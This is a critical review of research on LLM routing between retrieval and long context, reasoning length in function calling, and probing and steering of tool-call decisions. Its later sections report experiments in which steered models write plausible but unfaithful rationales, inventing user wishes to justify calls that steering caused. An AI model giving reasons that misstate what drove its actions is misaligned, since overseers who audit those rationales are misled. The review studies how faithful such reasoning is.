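To score the router, Chen and colleagues had both methods answer each question and compared the quality of the answers. If U is the quality, the "ideal label" is

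long context if U(long context) > U(retrieval), and retrieval otherwise.

The ideal label for each question is the method that scored higher, and ties go to retrieval because it is cheaper. For the Stella question, long context scored 4 and retrieval scored 3, so the label is long context. For the question about the paper's topic, both methods scored 4, so the label is retrieval. Routing accuracy is the share of choices that match the label.

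Ties are common enough to make retrieval the right choice for most questions. A router that always picks retrieval has an accuracy of 0.66 when Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, writes the answers, or 0.60 when the model uses its thinking mode. A router therefore has to exceed these accuracies, not just 0.5, to show skill.

### Structured, free-form and direct choice

With one sample per question, routing accuracy was about 0.53 for direct choice and 0.70 for structured reasoning. Chen and colleagues plot the accuracy of free-form reasoning but don't give a number, saying only that 0.70 is substantially higher than both alternatives. Direct choice thus did worse than always picking retrieval, while structured reasoning beat that baseline by four to ten points.

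However, the structured prompt contains more than instructions to reason. Its rules for ties repeat the rule that defines the ideal label. A router without this rule can't be expected to match the scoring of ties, although Chen and colleagues write that the guidelines add no new knowledge. They do not print the other two prompts, which may have lacked the rules.

The ablations suggest that the decision rules matter more than any single reasoning step. With the full prompt, accuracy in this test was 0.68. Removing any one of the six steps lowered it by at most 0.02, and removing the reflection lowered it by 0.03. Removing the decision rules lowered it by 0.11, to 0.57. The router still wrote out all six steps in that case, but its accuracy was only 0.04 above the 0.53 for direct choice, although the two figures come from different tests. The steps may still matter together, since the remaining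 five can make up for a missing one. Testing this would require a router that has the rules but writes no steps, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

Without the rules, the average answer score stayed at 3.38, but the router chose less accurately and wasted money by sending 45.3 per cent of questions to the long-context method instead of 20.7 per cent.

The next table gives results on the LaRA test questions with Qwen3-235B answering in thinking mode. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy of a router that sends the same share of questions to long context but chooses them at random.

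| Router | Answer score (1 to 4) | Sent to long context (%) | Routing accuracy | Random picks at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieval | 3.33 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always long context | 3.51 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Self-Route | 3.34 | 33.9 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Pre-Route, Qwen3-235B | 3.43 | 27.2 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Pre-Route, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.41 | 40.6 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Pre-Route, trained Qwen3-1.7B | 3.43 | 22.7 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

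The large router clearly does better than random choice, so it can identify to some extent which questions need the whole document. The small model, given the same prompt, wrote the same six steps but did little better than chance. It caught up only after training on the large models' rationales. Prescribed reasoning helps a router that can already assess the points it has to write about, or has learned to assess them.

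Most of the trained router's lead over Self-Route comes from questions for which retrieval is enough. Its accuracy was 0.75 against Self-Route's 0.22 on questions that the document does not answer, and 0.88 against 0.69 on questions about a single fact. The lead was smaller on questions that require reasoning, at 0.59 against 0.53, and Self-Route was ahead by 0.64 to 0.62 on the hardest type, labelled "complex". One would expect a written analysis of scattered evidence to help most on these last two types.

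Chen and colleagues also compared the trained router with two conventional classifiers, to separate the value of the reasoning from that of the metadata. One was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read, and the other was a random forest, which combines many such trees. Averaged over three answering models, accuracy was 0.708 for Pre-Route, 0.641 for the random forest and 0.572 for the decision tree. But the classifiers received only the question's length, the document's length and labels for the type and difficulty, whereas Pre-Route reads the question itself and can use words in it such as "repeatedly". A fairer control would be the same small language model, trained on the same inputs to name a method without a rationale. SCOPE includes a version of its router trained in this way, but Chen and colleagues did not train one.

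### Eight tries at a two-way choice

Chen and colleagues argue that language models already have the ability to route but use it inconsistently. Their main evidence is an experiment in which the router made up to eight choices per question and was scored on the best one. With one sample, direct choice scored 0.53 and structured reasoning scored 0.70; with eight, both scored 0.87. They take this to mean that the guidelines bring out an existing ability on the first try.

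Everything depends on how they picked the best sample, which they don't state. It can't have been a majority vote. If a router is right 53 per cent of the time on average, a vote over eight independent samples can reach at most about 0.66, however its successes are spread over the questions. The likely method is to count a question as solved if any of the eight choices matches the ideal label. By that standard, a fair coin scores

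1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.996

and beats the language model. More generally, if pᵢ is the chance of success on question i, the expected score with k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, point out that this average approaches 1 as k grows, provided every pᵢ is above zero. In one of their tests the answers took only 30 possible values, and a model with no extra training on the task solved every problem at least once in 8,192 tries. Pre-Route has two possible answers. *INFUSER* (2026) left purely multiple-choice tasks out of its own multi-sample comparison because guessing inflates the score.

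The model's 0.87 is lower than the coin's 0.996 because the model makes the same wrong choice every time on some questions. This doesn't show that it can tell which method is right, either. Suppose retrieval is right for 60 per cent of questions. A router that can't tell which method is right and one that sometimes can could both score about 0.87. The first flips a coin on a random 68 per cent of the questions and always picks retrieval on the rest. The second picks the right method 61 per cent of the time on 87 per cent of the questions and always picks the wrong one on the rest.

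| Invented router | One sample | Any of eight right | Majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Partly informed | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Both match the reported figures for direct choice, and only the vote distinguishes them. A vote is taken without knowing the right answer, so its score improves only if the router usually chooses correctly on enough questions. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports the same divergence in other tasks, where scores that count a problem as solved if any sample is correct keep rising, while majority-vote scores can level off early. Dragoi and colleagues propose a related measure, the share of problems on which at least a given fraction of the samples is correct.

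The flatter curve for structured reasoning shows only that its samples agree more often. A router that always chose retrieval would have a perfectly flat curve. The only usable results from this experiment are the first points on the two curves, 0.53 and 0.70, because they don't involve selecting among samples.

### Reading the right choice from the activations

The second piece of evidence for a hidden ability comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. If a probe can predict the ideal label, the activations contain information about the right choice. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy was 0.396 after the free-form prompt, 0.521 after the direct prompt and 0.625 after the structured prompt. Training the model on rationales raised the structured-prompt accuracy to 0.639. For the larger Qwen3-8B, tested with only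 two of the prompts, accuracy was again lower after the free-form prompt (0.465) than after the direct prompt (0.549).

Free-form reasoning comes last in both models, which suggests that reasoning isn't always better than none. But the absolute figures are low. Always guessing retrieval would score 0.60 to 0.66 on the LaRA questions, about the same as the best probe. Chen and colleagues don't mention whether they balanced the two labels for this test. If they did, the baseline would be 0.5 and the structured result would look better.

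The samples also seem small. All six accuracies for the ideal label correspond to whole numbers out of 144 (0.625 is 90 and 0.639 is 92), so training probably added two correct answers. With 144 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about four points. The ten-point gap between the structured and direct prompts is suggestive at best, and is far too little evidence that the model's activations already encode the best routing boundary.

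### New documents and the cost of a decision

To test unfamiliar requests, Chen and colleagues used LongBench-v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions on material that includes code repositories, dialogues and tables. They report higher routing accuracy than Self-Route in most settings, but these accuracies do not fit their own definition. Qwen3-235B, with thinking turned off, answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly when it read the whole document, so reading the whole document can have beaten retrieval on at most 47 per cent. Yet they report an accuracy of 54 per cent for a router that always reads the whole document. The share of correct answers and the use of long context are more reliable measures.

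With the same model answering in thinking mode, Chen and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages between 5, 7 and 10. The large Pre-Route router answered 47 to 50 per cent of questions correctly and sent 38 to 41 per cent to long context. Self-Route answered 49 to 50 per cent correctly and sent 44 to 52 per cent to long context. On new material, Pre-Route's advantage was therefore lower cost at about the same accuracy.

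Pre-Route also worked with fewer details about the document. On LaRA, when the router had only the question, the document's length and its opening lines, accuracy fell by two to four points but stayed well above Self-Route's.

Writing the rationale accounts for two thirds of the large router's cost. For each decision, this router reads about 1,200 tokens and writes 650, which costs 0.107 cents in total. The trained small router writes slightly more but costs only 0.016 cents. Chen and colleagues put Self-Route's routing cost at 0.076 cents, although this includes the cost of the answer when retrieval succeeds.

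The router's choices affect the total cost much more than the rationale does. At these prices and the rates in the LaRA table, answering 1,000 questions about 100,000-token documents costs about $10.25 with Self-Route, $9.24 with the large Pre-Route router and $7.10 with the small trained one, excluding search. The rationale is easily worth its cost if it prevents even a few unnecessary readings of the whole document.

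### Right choices and true reasons

The small router learned from rationales written by Qwen3-235B and another large model, DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues kept only the rationales that ended in the ideal label. Unlike SCOPE's teacher, these teachers were not shown the right answer before writing, and there is evidence that this works better. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the student lost 16.2 points on a mathematics test when its teacher had been shown the answer, whereas students of a teacher that had not been shown it kept practically all of their accuracy.

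The same paper warns that a filter for correct answers cannot detect how a text was produced. This limit is severe when there are only two possible answers. Faulty reasoning about a mathematics problem seldom arrives at the right number, but if a teacher wrote "this is a localised fact" about every question and chose retrieval, 60 per cent of its rationales would pass in the setting of the LaRA table. For the Stella question, one rationale might cite the word "repeatedly" and another might assert that novels always require a full reading. The filter would keep both because both choose long context. It selects for correct choices, which helps the student's accuracy, but does not test whether the stated reason produced the choice.

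Training on good rationales also does not ensure that the student's answers follow from the reasoning it writes. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained several models on correct reasoning followed by correct answers. After this training, Qwen3-1.7B, the model that Chen and colleagues trained, wrote correct reasoning before a wrong answer in about 43 per cent of samples on one set of questions, 93 per cent on another and 4 per cent on a third.

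Chen and colleagues call Pre-Route's decisions "explainable" because a person can read the steps, but they report no test of whether the rationales are faithful. The closest evidence comes from ablations that remove an instruction from the prompt for every question. These show that the instructions affect how often the router chooses long context, but they don't show that the judgement written for a particular question determined the choice.

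An experimenter could test this directly by changing the written judgement in Pre-Route's second step from "scattered" to "concentrated", adjusting the later steps to match, and seeing whether the router switches to retrieval. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought that passes such a test "necessary" to the answer.

A related test is to change the request and check whether the choice changes as expected. *JPO* (2026), which trained models to predict criminal judgments from rationales, measured how often a counterfactual change to a case moved the cited law, the charge or the sentence in the legally expected direction. The rate was 0.83 for the final model, but 0.60 when the teacher had been free to start from the known judgment and justify it. A similar test for Pre-Route would be to delete "repeatedly" from the Stella question. Chen and colleagues attribute the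 router's choice to that word, but they don't report what the router chooses without it.

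## Function calls: how the length of the reasoning changes the choice

In a function call, a language model reads a request and the descriptions of some functions, then writes the name of one function and the values to send to it. Each task has a known right answer, so researchers can vary how much the model writes before the call and count the errors. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) did this with small models and found that about a sentence of reasoning greatly improved accuracy, while a few hundred tokens often reduced it. Results from other 2026 studies conflict on whether more reasoning improves the choice of tool, partly because the studies changed different things.

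### From 0 to 512 tokens

Qi used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, each with two to four candidate functions. When the reasoning budget was zero tokens, Qi prompted the model to write the call immediately. With a larger budget, Qi prompted it to think step by step, and the software cut the reasoning off at the limit and added a line introducing the call. A call counted as correct only if both the function and its arguments matched the benchmark's answer. The table gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's results as percentages of all tasks.

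| Tokens of reasoning | Correct call | Right function, wrong arguments | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 19.5 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 38.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 29.0 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 1.5 |

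The model chose the right function on 63.5 per cent of tasks without reasoning, 96.0 per cent with 32 tokens of reasoning, and 52.5 per cent with 256 (the sum of the first two columns of results). When it chose the right function, it also got the arguments right 69 per cent of the time without reasoning and 67 per cent of the time with 32 tokens. Brief reasoning therefore helped this model only by improving its choice of function.

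Even 32 tokens of reasoning spoiled 20 calls that the model had got right without any, though they corrected 60 others. Qi tried to use the model's initial uncertainty about the functions to predict which tasks would benefit from reasoning, but no rule based on that uncertainty did better than always writing 32 tokens.

Two other models also did best at 32 tokens: Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

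| Tokens of reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, correct calls (%) | Phi-3-mini, correct calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 29.5 |
| 32 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 64 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| 128 | 36.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 | 18.0 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 14.0 | 57.5 |

The scores without reasoning look suspiciously low, and both larger models oddly score below the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The prompt for immediate answers may be part of the reason. Without reasoning, the 7B model chose a wrong function from the list in only 16.0 per cent of tasks and invented one in under 1 per cent. Better choices of function can therefore account for at most 17 of the 42 points it gained with 32 tokens of reasoning. The rest must come from better arguments or formatting.

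### What goes wrong after 256 tokens

Qi concludes that long reasoning misdirects the model. In one task about displacement, the 1.5B model chose the correct function after 32 tokens of reasoning but called a nonexistent "find_max_value" after 256. In a weather task, it called another nonexistent function, "photosynthesis.process".

Another experiment in the same paper suggests a different explanation. Qi let the models reason freely, then had software insert whichever listed function name the model gave the highest probability. Without reasoning, this procedure picked a wrong function in 24.5 per cent of tasks for the 1.5B model and 9.5 per cent for the 7B model. After 256 tokens of reasoning, it picked no wrong functions for either model. On these figures, long reasoning helped the models tell the listed functions apart, and the errors arose when they wrote the call freely.

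The Qwen models may have kept generating text after dealing with the request. They filled every token budget, whereas Phi-3 stopped early in 68 per cent of tasks at the 256-token limit and lost much less accuracy. A model that has to keep generating may start on a new, made-up problem and then write a call for that one. A photosynthesis function in answer to a weather question would fit this explanation, as would some failed calls that Qi prints from another condition, in which the model starts a new user's message where the arguments should be.

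Qi argues that the cut-offs can't have pushed the models past a natural stopping point, since the models never stopped by themselves. But a model that fails to stop when it has finished would produce the same pattern. On 100 of the tasks, Qi also repeated the format instructions just before the call. Accuracy at 256 tokens was 15 per cent with the reminder and 22 per cent without it. This makes a simple formatting problem unlikely, but a reminder about format does not refocus the model on the original request.

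### Naming the function first

To stop the model from inventing functions, Qi wrote a template that ends with "Function:", so the model has to begin by naming a function. The model then lists the main arguments and writes the full call. The first part takes at most 30 tokens.

With this template, 64.0 per cent of the 1.5B model's calls and 83.0 per cent of the 7B model's were correct, about the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. No final call contained an invented function or a wrong one from the list. Qi calls this a structural guarantee, which is too strong. With 32 tokens of free reasoning, the 1.5B model had invented only five functions in 200 tasks. With the template, it still named an unlisted function in the first line in 0.5 per cent of tasks, and the 7B model did so in 1.5 per cent.

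The template's "reasoning" explains very little, because it starts with the choice. In the weather task, an operator would read the name of the function that takes coordinates, followed by the coordinates, both of which are already in the call. HuggingGPT also put the choice first, but it then asked for a reason. Free reasoning comes before the choice, but with a 32-token limit the software cut off all of the Qwen models' rationales, so the operator may get only part of a sentence.

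The template also casts doubt on the idea that the model needs a reason to choose well. Neither the template nor the prompt for immediate answers asks for reasoning before the function, yet the 1.5B model picked a wrong function from the list in 30.5 per cent of tasks with the immediate-answer prompt and in none with the template. The wording and layout of the prompt seem to matter a great deal. In a finer test on 100 tasks, accuracy was 41 per cent with no reasoning, 68 per cent with 8 tokens, 69 per cent with 16 and 63 per cent with 32. One of Qi's printed rationales opens with "To calculate the area of a triangle with" and gives its reason, Heron's formula, only at the end, so the first eight tokens of such a text would only restate the request.

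Software can let the model reason briefly and then restrict it to the listed function names, which keeps a reason before the choice and rules out invented functions. With Qi's version of this method, the 1.5B model made 62.5 per cent of calls correctly, about the same as with the template. The 7B model made only 63.5 per cent correctly, although it always chose the right function, because it often wrote bad arguments after the software had inserted the name.

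Qi attributes the loss to the inserted text. That text must have differed from what the model would have written, perhaps in punctuation or in how the name was split into tokens, because identical tokens would have had the same effect if the model had written them itself. A better implementation might avoid the loss. Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action in Arabic*, note that commercial providers already offer output constrained to a given structure. Reliability and interpretability therefore do conflict in Qi's template, but they need not conflict in function calling generally.

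These results come from small models released in 2024, tested on one benchmark of single function calls. None of the models had special training in long reasoning, and Qi expects that models with such training might do best with far more than 32 tokens of reasoning.

### Training on reasons for choosing a tool

The strongest result in favour of rationales comes from *AutoTool* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 200,000 worked examples that include a reason before each tool call. The paper reports that the rationales increased successful tool executions by 13.5 per cent and improved the final results. A tool can run successfully without being the best one for the job, so the 13.5 per cent does not directly measure better choices.

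AutoTool writes its rationale first, but it doesn't then write the tool's name. The model produces a vector, a list of numbers, and the system compares it with a stored vector for each tool's description. If d_k is the distance to tool k, the probability of choosing that tool is

p(k) = exp(−γ · d_k²) / Σ_j exp(−γ · d_j²)

where γ controls how strongly the system favours the closest tool. With γ set to 1 and squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 3, three tools would have probabilities of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. The rationale can influence the vector, but an operator can't read the vector to check whether it did.

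The training rationales also resemble SCOPE's. DeepSeek-R1 wrote them for tool calls that already appeared in the examples, and another model filtered out those that led to the wrong tool. Later in training, the reward included a score for the quality of the reasoning, which the rewards in Router-R1 and SCOPE lack. This score rewards reasons that the scoring model rates highly, which is closer to rewarding plausibility than faithfulness.

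AutoTool works well with new tools. When Zou and colleagues restricted it to 886 tools it had not seen in training, its scores on a mathematics test and on HotpotQA fell by less than 2 per cent. But they attribute this to how it matches descriptions, which would work for a new tool with or without a rationale, and the test did not separate the effect of the matching from that of the rationale.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, changed the length of the reasoning in the training examples instead of adding or removing reasoning. Their model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers questions about images and can zoom in, run code or use no tool at all. They trained it first on the examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

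Hu and colleagues tested the effect of length most directly by cutting about half of the reasoning before each call in one set of examples. They kept the opening sentences and the last one, and left the questions, calls and results unchanged. They repeated the shortened examples more often so that the model saw about as many tokens of reasoning overall. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on 6,431 test questions was 67.92 per cent with the full reasoning and 65.85 per cent with the shortened version, which scored lower on all five benchmarks.

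The difference of 2.07 points is about 2.5 times the standard error for two separate samples of that size, though this ignores variation between training runs. The cause is less clear, because removing the middle of an argument makes it incoherent as well as shorter. A concise rationale that kept the link between the evidence and the function call might have done just as well.

A related experiment gives some idea of which decisions improve. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the examples with the most reasoning per call and compared it with a model trained on the whole set. They had GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, judge samples of both models' tool use.

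| Judged after reinforcement learning (%) | MathVista, all examples | MathVista, longest reasoning | WeMath, all examples | WeMath, longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call was justified | 62.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 43.8 |
| Tool and arguments were appropriate | 21.5 | 35.5 | 57.1 | 65.6 |
| Model used the code's result correctly | 41.9 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 84.2 |

On both sets of questions, the model trained on longer reasoning built better calls and made better use of the results. Whether it was also better at deciding to use a tool depended on the questions. Its overall accuracy was 69.75 per cent, against 66.24 per cent for the model trained on the whole set. But a model trained on a random selection with a similar mix of examples reached 68.39 per cent, so only 1.36 points of the 3.51-point gain can be attributed to the length of the reasoning before each call.

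### Searching among 16,000 functions

More reasoning did not help when the model had to find its tools first. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a search engine over 16,464 functions and asked them to select all the functions needed for a request, such as finding diving sites in Thailand and somewhere to stay nearby. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model omits necessary functions or adds unnecessary ones.

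Switching on the built-in thinking mode lowered F1 for all three models Dai and colleagues tested. F1 fell from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.461 to 0.268 for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. They suggest that the extra reasoning may have broadened the searches or led them away from the functions the request needed.

These models had no training for the task, so Dai and colleagues also trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning, with and without a reasoning step before each search. For Qwen3-4B, reasoning lowered F1 from 0.531 to 0.496 but raised the share of requests with exactly the right set of functions from 31.6 to 33.1 per cent. That rise is about 11 of the 765 test requests and could easily be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning lowered both scores.

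Qwen3-4B's F1 rose in all three groups of new requests that used familiar tools, but fell in all three groups that required tools absent from training. The largest fall was from 0.617 to 0.434. This matters for the robustness claim because a router that reasons about descriptions would be expected to have its advantage with new tools. For Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning lowered F1 in five of the six groups. Dai and colleagues report one run of each version, and the groups average about 130 requests, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

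Dai and colleagues noticed that the written thoughts often just paraphrased the request. They rewarded the model for finding and selecting the right functions, but not for useful reasoning.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | What the model chooses | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi | one of 2 to 4 functions | length of the text before the call, without training | exactly correct calls |
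| Zou and colleagues | a tool from a pool of up to 1,346 | rationales in the training examples | successful executions and final results |
| Hu and colleagues | zoom, code or no tool | length of the reasoning in the training examples | correct final answers |
| Dai and colleagues | a set from 16,464 functions | thinking mode, or a trained reasoning step | match with the correct set |

Differences in the kind of training probably explain part of the disagreement. AutoTool and PRIOR both learned from worked examples that connect the situation to the tool, and both did better with fuller reasoning. ToolSearcher's reasoning version had no comparable examples. This fits Dai and colleagues' remark about paraphrases, since a model that has never seen a useful reason for a search is less likely to write one.

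The task could matter as much as the training. A question about a chart may require the model to work out which number is missing before it can write any code. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a model mistook one product generation's revenue for the total, so its code divided by the wrong number. A request for diving sites, by contrast, already contains the words that a search needs, and more text can only dilute them. Qi's tasks are similar, which may be why eight tokens were enough. Separating the effect of the task from that of training would require training the same model with and without worked rationales on both kinds of task.

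A fifth study held the model and task constant and showed how far training can replace written reasoning. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, worked with Qwen3-8B on simulated requests to an online shop. Without further training, the model called tools much less accurately when they turned its thinking off. They then had a teacher model attempt each request several times, with thinking on and off, and trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the higher-scoring attempts. The score of an attempt is

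r = correct − α · s · n

Here "correct" is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if not, n is the number of sentences of reasoning, and s is the share of attempts at the same request that succeeded. Reasoning of the same length lowers the score more on easy requests, where s is higher. With α at 0.01, a correct attempt with 12 sentences of reasoning scores 0.90 if five of six attempts succeeded, but 0.98 if only one did.

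After this training, the model made 89.24 per cent of its calls correctly and wrote a rationale for only 6.1 per cent of all calls. These rationales averaged about 15 tokens. Writing so little saves money for a company that pays by the token, but an auditor would find no stated reason for about 94 per cent of the calls.

In Nacar and colleagues' work on Arabic function calls, a model with 270 million parameters named the right function in 62 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the dialect. A version that reasons first reached 99.2 per cent. But the gap can't be attributed to the reasoning, because they tested that version on a separate set of 240 requests and had given it further training, including extra examples of when not to call a tool.

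### Larger models

There is less evidence on frontier models, and it is mixed. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, found that most models did better in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. It attributes this largely to overthinking. In one case, after a first query failed, Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking adjusted the parameters and found the answer. With thinking, it changed several parameters at once on each attempt and never found a working combination.

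In another case, a model had to find where a clash took place. Without thinking, it tried the two countries named in the question in turn and succeeded. With thinking, it tried to infer other locations. In both examples, the model had already chosen the tool and was deciding what to send to it. The third example does concern the choice of tool, because the model left out a tool it assumed it had already called. These cases illustrate how reasoning can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does.

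Dai and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.569 and 0.560 on their search task, but they did not compare each model's performance with thinking on and off. Their trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.531 without writing any reasoning before its searches, so on this task training made up for most of the difference in size.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes similar failures in a model that directs other components. With thinking on, the model tried to do a calculation in its reasoning and never called the code tool, which it had used correctly with thinking off. In another case, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and stopped without searching. An operator who read that rationale would have a good idea of what to fix, even though the reasoning had made the choice worse.

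## Tool decisions that can be read from the model before it reasons

The experiments on function calls varied the text a model writes before it acts. Another way to test a rationale is to examine the model's internal activations before it writes any reasons. If the activations already predict its choice, the reasons it then writes may only justify the choice without having influenced it.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict, before a model produced the first word of its reasoning, whether it would call a tool. They argue that the reasoning often rationalises this decision. But a decision can be predictable before it is settled, and other experiments from 2026 suggest that how early it is settled depends on the task.

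### Predicting the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. The main set was the *When2Call* benchmark (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025). It starts from human-written requests, each with a tool that can handle it. A language model then wrote variants. Some leave out a detail that the tool requires, so the right response is to ask for it. Others ask for something related that the tool can't provide, so the right response is to say so. The test set has 1,295 requests that need a tool call, 1,062 that need a follow-up question and 1,295 that the model should decline. The other set came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and mixes simple solvable requests with ones that no listed tool fits.

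For each request, Esakkiraja and colleagues let the model reason and respond, and recorded whether it called a tool. They then trained linear probes to predict this from the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. If x is the activation at one layer and one position in the text, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · x)

where w is a list of learned weights and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe predicts a tool call if p is at least 0.5. There was a separate probe for each sampled layer and for each of nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. Each probe faced requests that it had not seen in training.

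They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen request with a tool call gets a higher p than a randomly chosen request without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The score dropped early in the reasoning, about 5 per cent of the way through, then rose to nearly 1.0 by the end. The prediction before the reasoning matched the prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time, and the prediction at the end almost always matched what the model did.

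### Pushing the decision

A probe shows only that activations and decisions go together. To test whether the activations also affect the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. They built this steering vector from the activations just before the reasoning:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation over the requests where the model called a tool, and μ₋ is the average over the others. The steered activation is h + αv, where h is the original activation and α sets the strength. A positive α should inject a tool call and a negative α should suppress one. The table gives the shares of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, each based on 100 requests. GLM-Z1-9B had no non-reasoning mode.

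| Model and benchmark | Suppressed, with reasoning (%) | Injected, with reasoning (%) | Suppressed, no reasoning (%) | Injected, no reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, Berkeley | 26 | 53 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 | – | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, Berkeley | 58 | 79 | – | – |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated decision, whether a statement in a logic puzzle is true or false. This vector flipped no decisions, so the earlier flips did not come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction.

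The same technique can also change which tool a model picks. According to *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched the choice in 77 to 100 per cent of simple one-turn prompts, across 12 models. The models then wrote arguments that fitted the new tool.

These results show that the direction v can influence the decision, but not that the model had decided before it began to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed v from activations before the reasoning, but they added it while the model read the request and at every token it wrote afterwards, so v could have changed the reasoning as the model wrote it. An experiment to test whether the model decides before reasoning would add v only up to the last token before the reasoning.

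The pushes were also very large. An α of 1 would move the average no-tool activation onto the average tool activation. The largest α was 12, or 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on the Berkeley requests, where the activations were much larger. At α = 4, Qwen3-4B changed its decision on only 6 to 16 per cent of requests when it reasoned.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call, injecting the vector flipped 62 per cent of its decisions with reasoning and 29 per cent without. This gap would have no obvious cause if the decision were already final before the reasoning began. Longer outputs give the vector more tokens to act on, which could explain the gap, but the vector's effect would still build up while the model writes.

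### Reasons for an action that steering caused

One When2Call request is to "play baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it could not play audio, and it told the user so. With a tool call injected, it again wrote that the tool only adjusts the volume. It then generated guesses about what the user might want and wrote, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100." It called the tool with that value.

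To find out how common such arguments are, Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the steered and unsteered responses and put each pair into one of six categories. Three categories cover reasoning in favor of the new action: fluent arguments with no sign of conflict, arguments that rely on invented facts, values or wishes of the user, and arguments that acknowledge an obstacle but dismiss it on weak grounds. The table counts these three together, among the flipped decisions that both models put into the same category.

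| Model and benchmark | Injected calls: argued for the new action | Suppressed calls: argued for the new action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 58 of 58 | 7 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, Berkeley | 38 of 38 | 5 of 13 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 18 of 18 | 2 of 9 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, Berkeley | 43 of 47 | 13 of 39 |
| Total | 157 of 161 (98%) | 27 of 88 (31%) |

Invented support alone accounts for 108 of the 161 injected calls. When steering suppressed a call, the judges mostly saw long hedging or visible wavering instead. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched immediately. Under steering, it reasoned at length about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, then requested more details.

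The task probably explains part of the difference between the two directions. To call a tool that doesn't fit, a model has to supply something missing, such as a value or a wish the user never expressed, whereas to withhold a call it only has to raise a doubt. The table leaves out the flips on which the judges disagreed, which were about a quarter of the injected ones and well over a third of the suppressed ones.

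The injected calls are the worrying ones for an auditor, because the steering caused the volume call while the written reasons give a different explanation that a hurried reader might accept. The rationale may still have influenced the choice without being faithful. In the steered text, the model argues for using the volume tool and then uses it, so the vector may have worked by changing what the model wrote.

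### What a probe may be reading

A probe might predict a tool call from features of the request rather than from a decision the model has already made. Of the 3,652 When2Call test requests, 258 list no tools. The requests that need a tool keep their original human wording, whereas a language model rewrote the rest, so style is also a clue. In the Berkeley requests that no listed tool fits, the tools often have little to do with the subject, as Ross and colleagues point out. A classifier that sees only the text of the request would show how much of the prediction such clues can explain, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report one.

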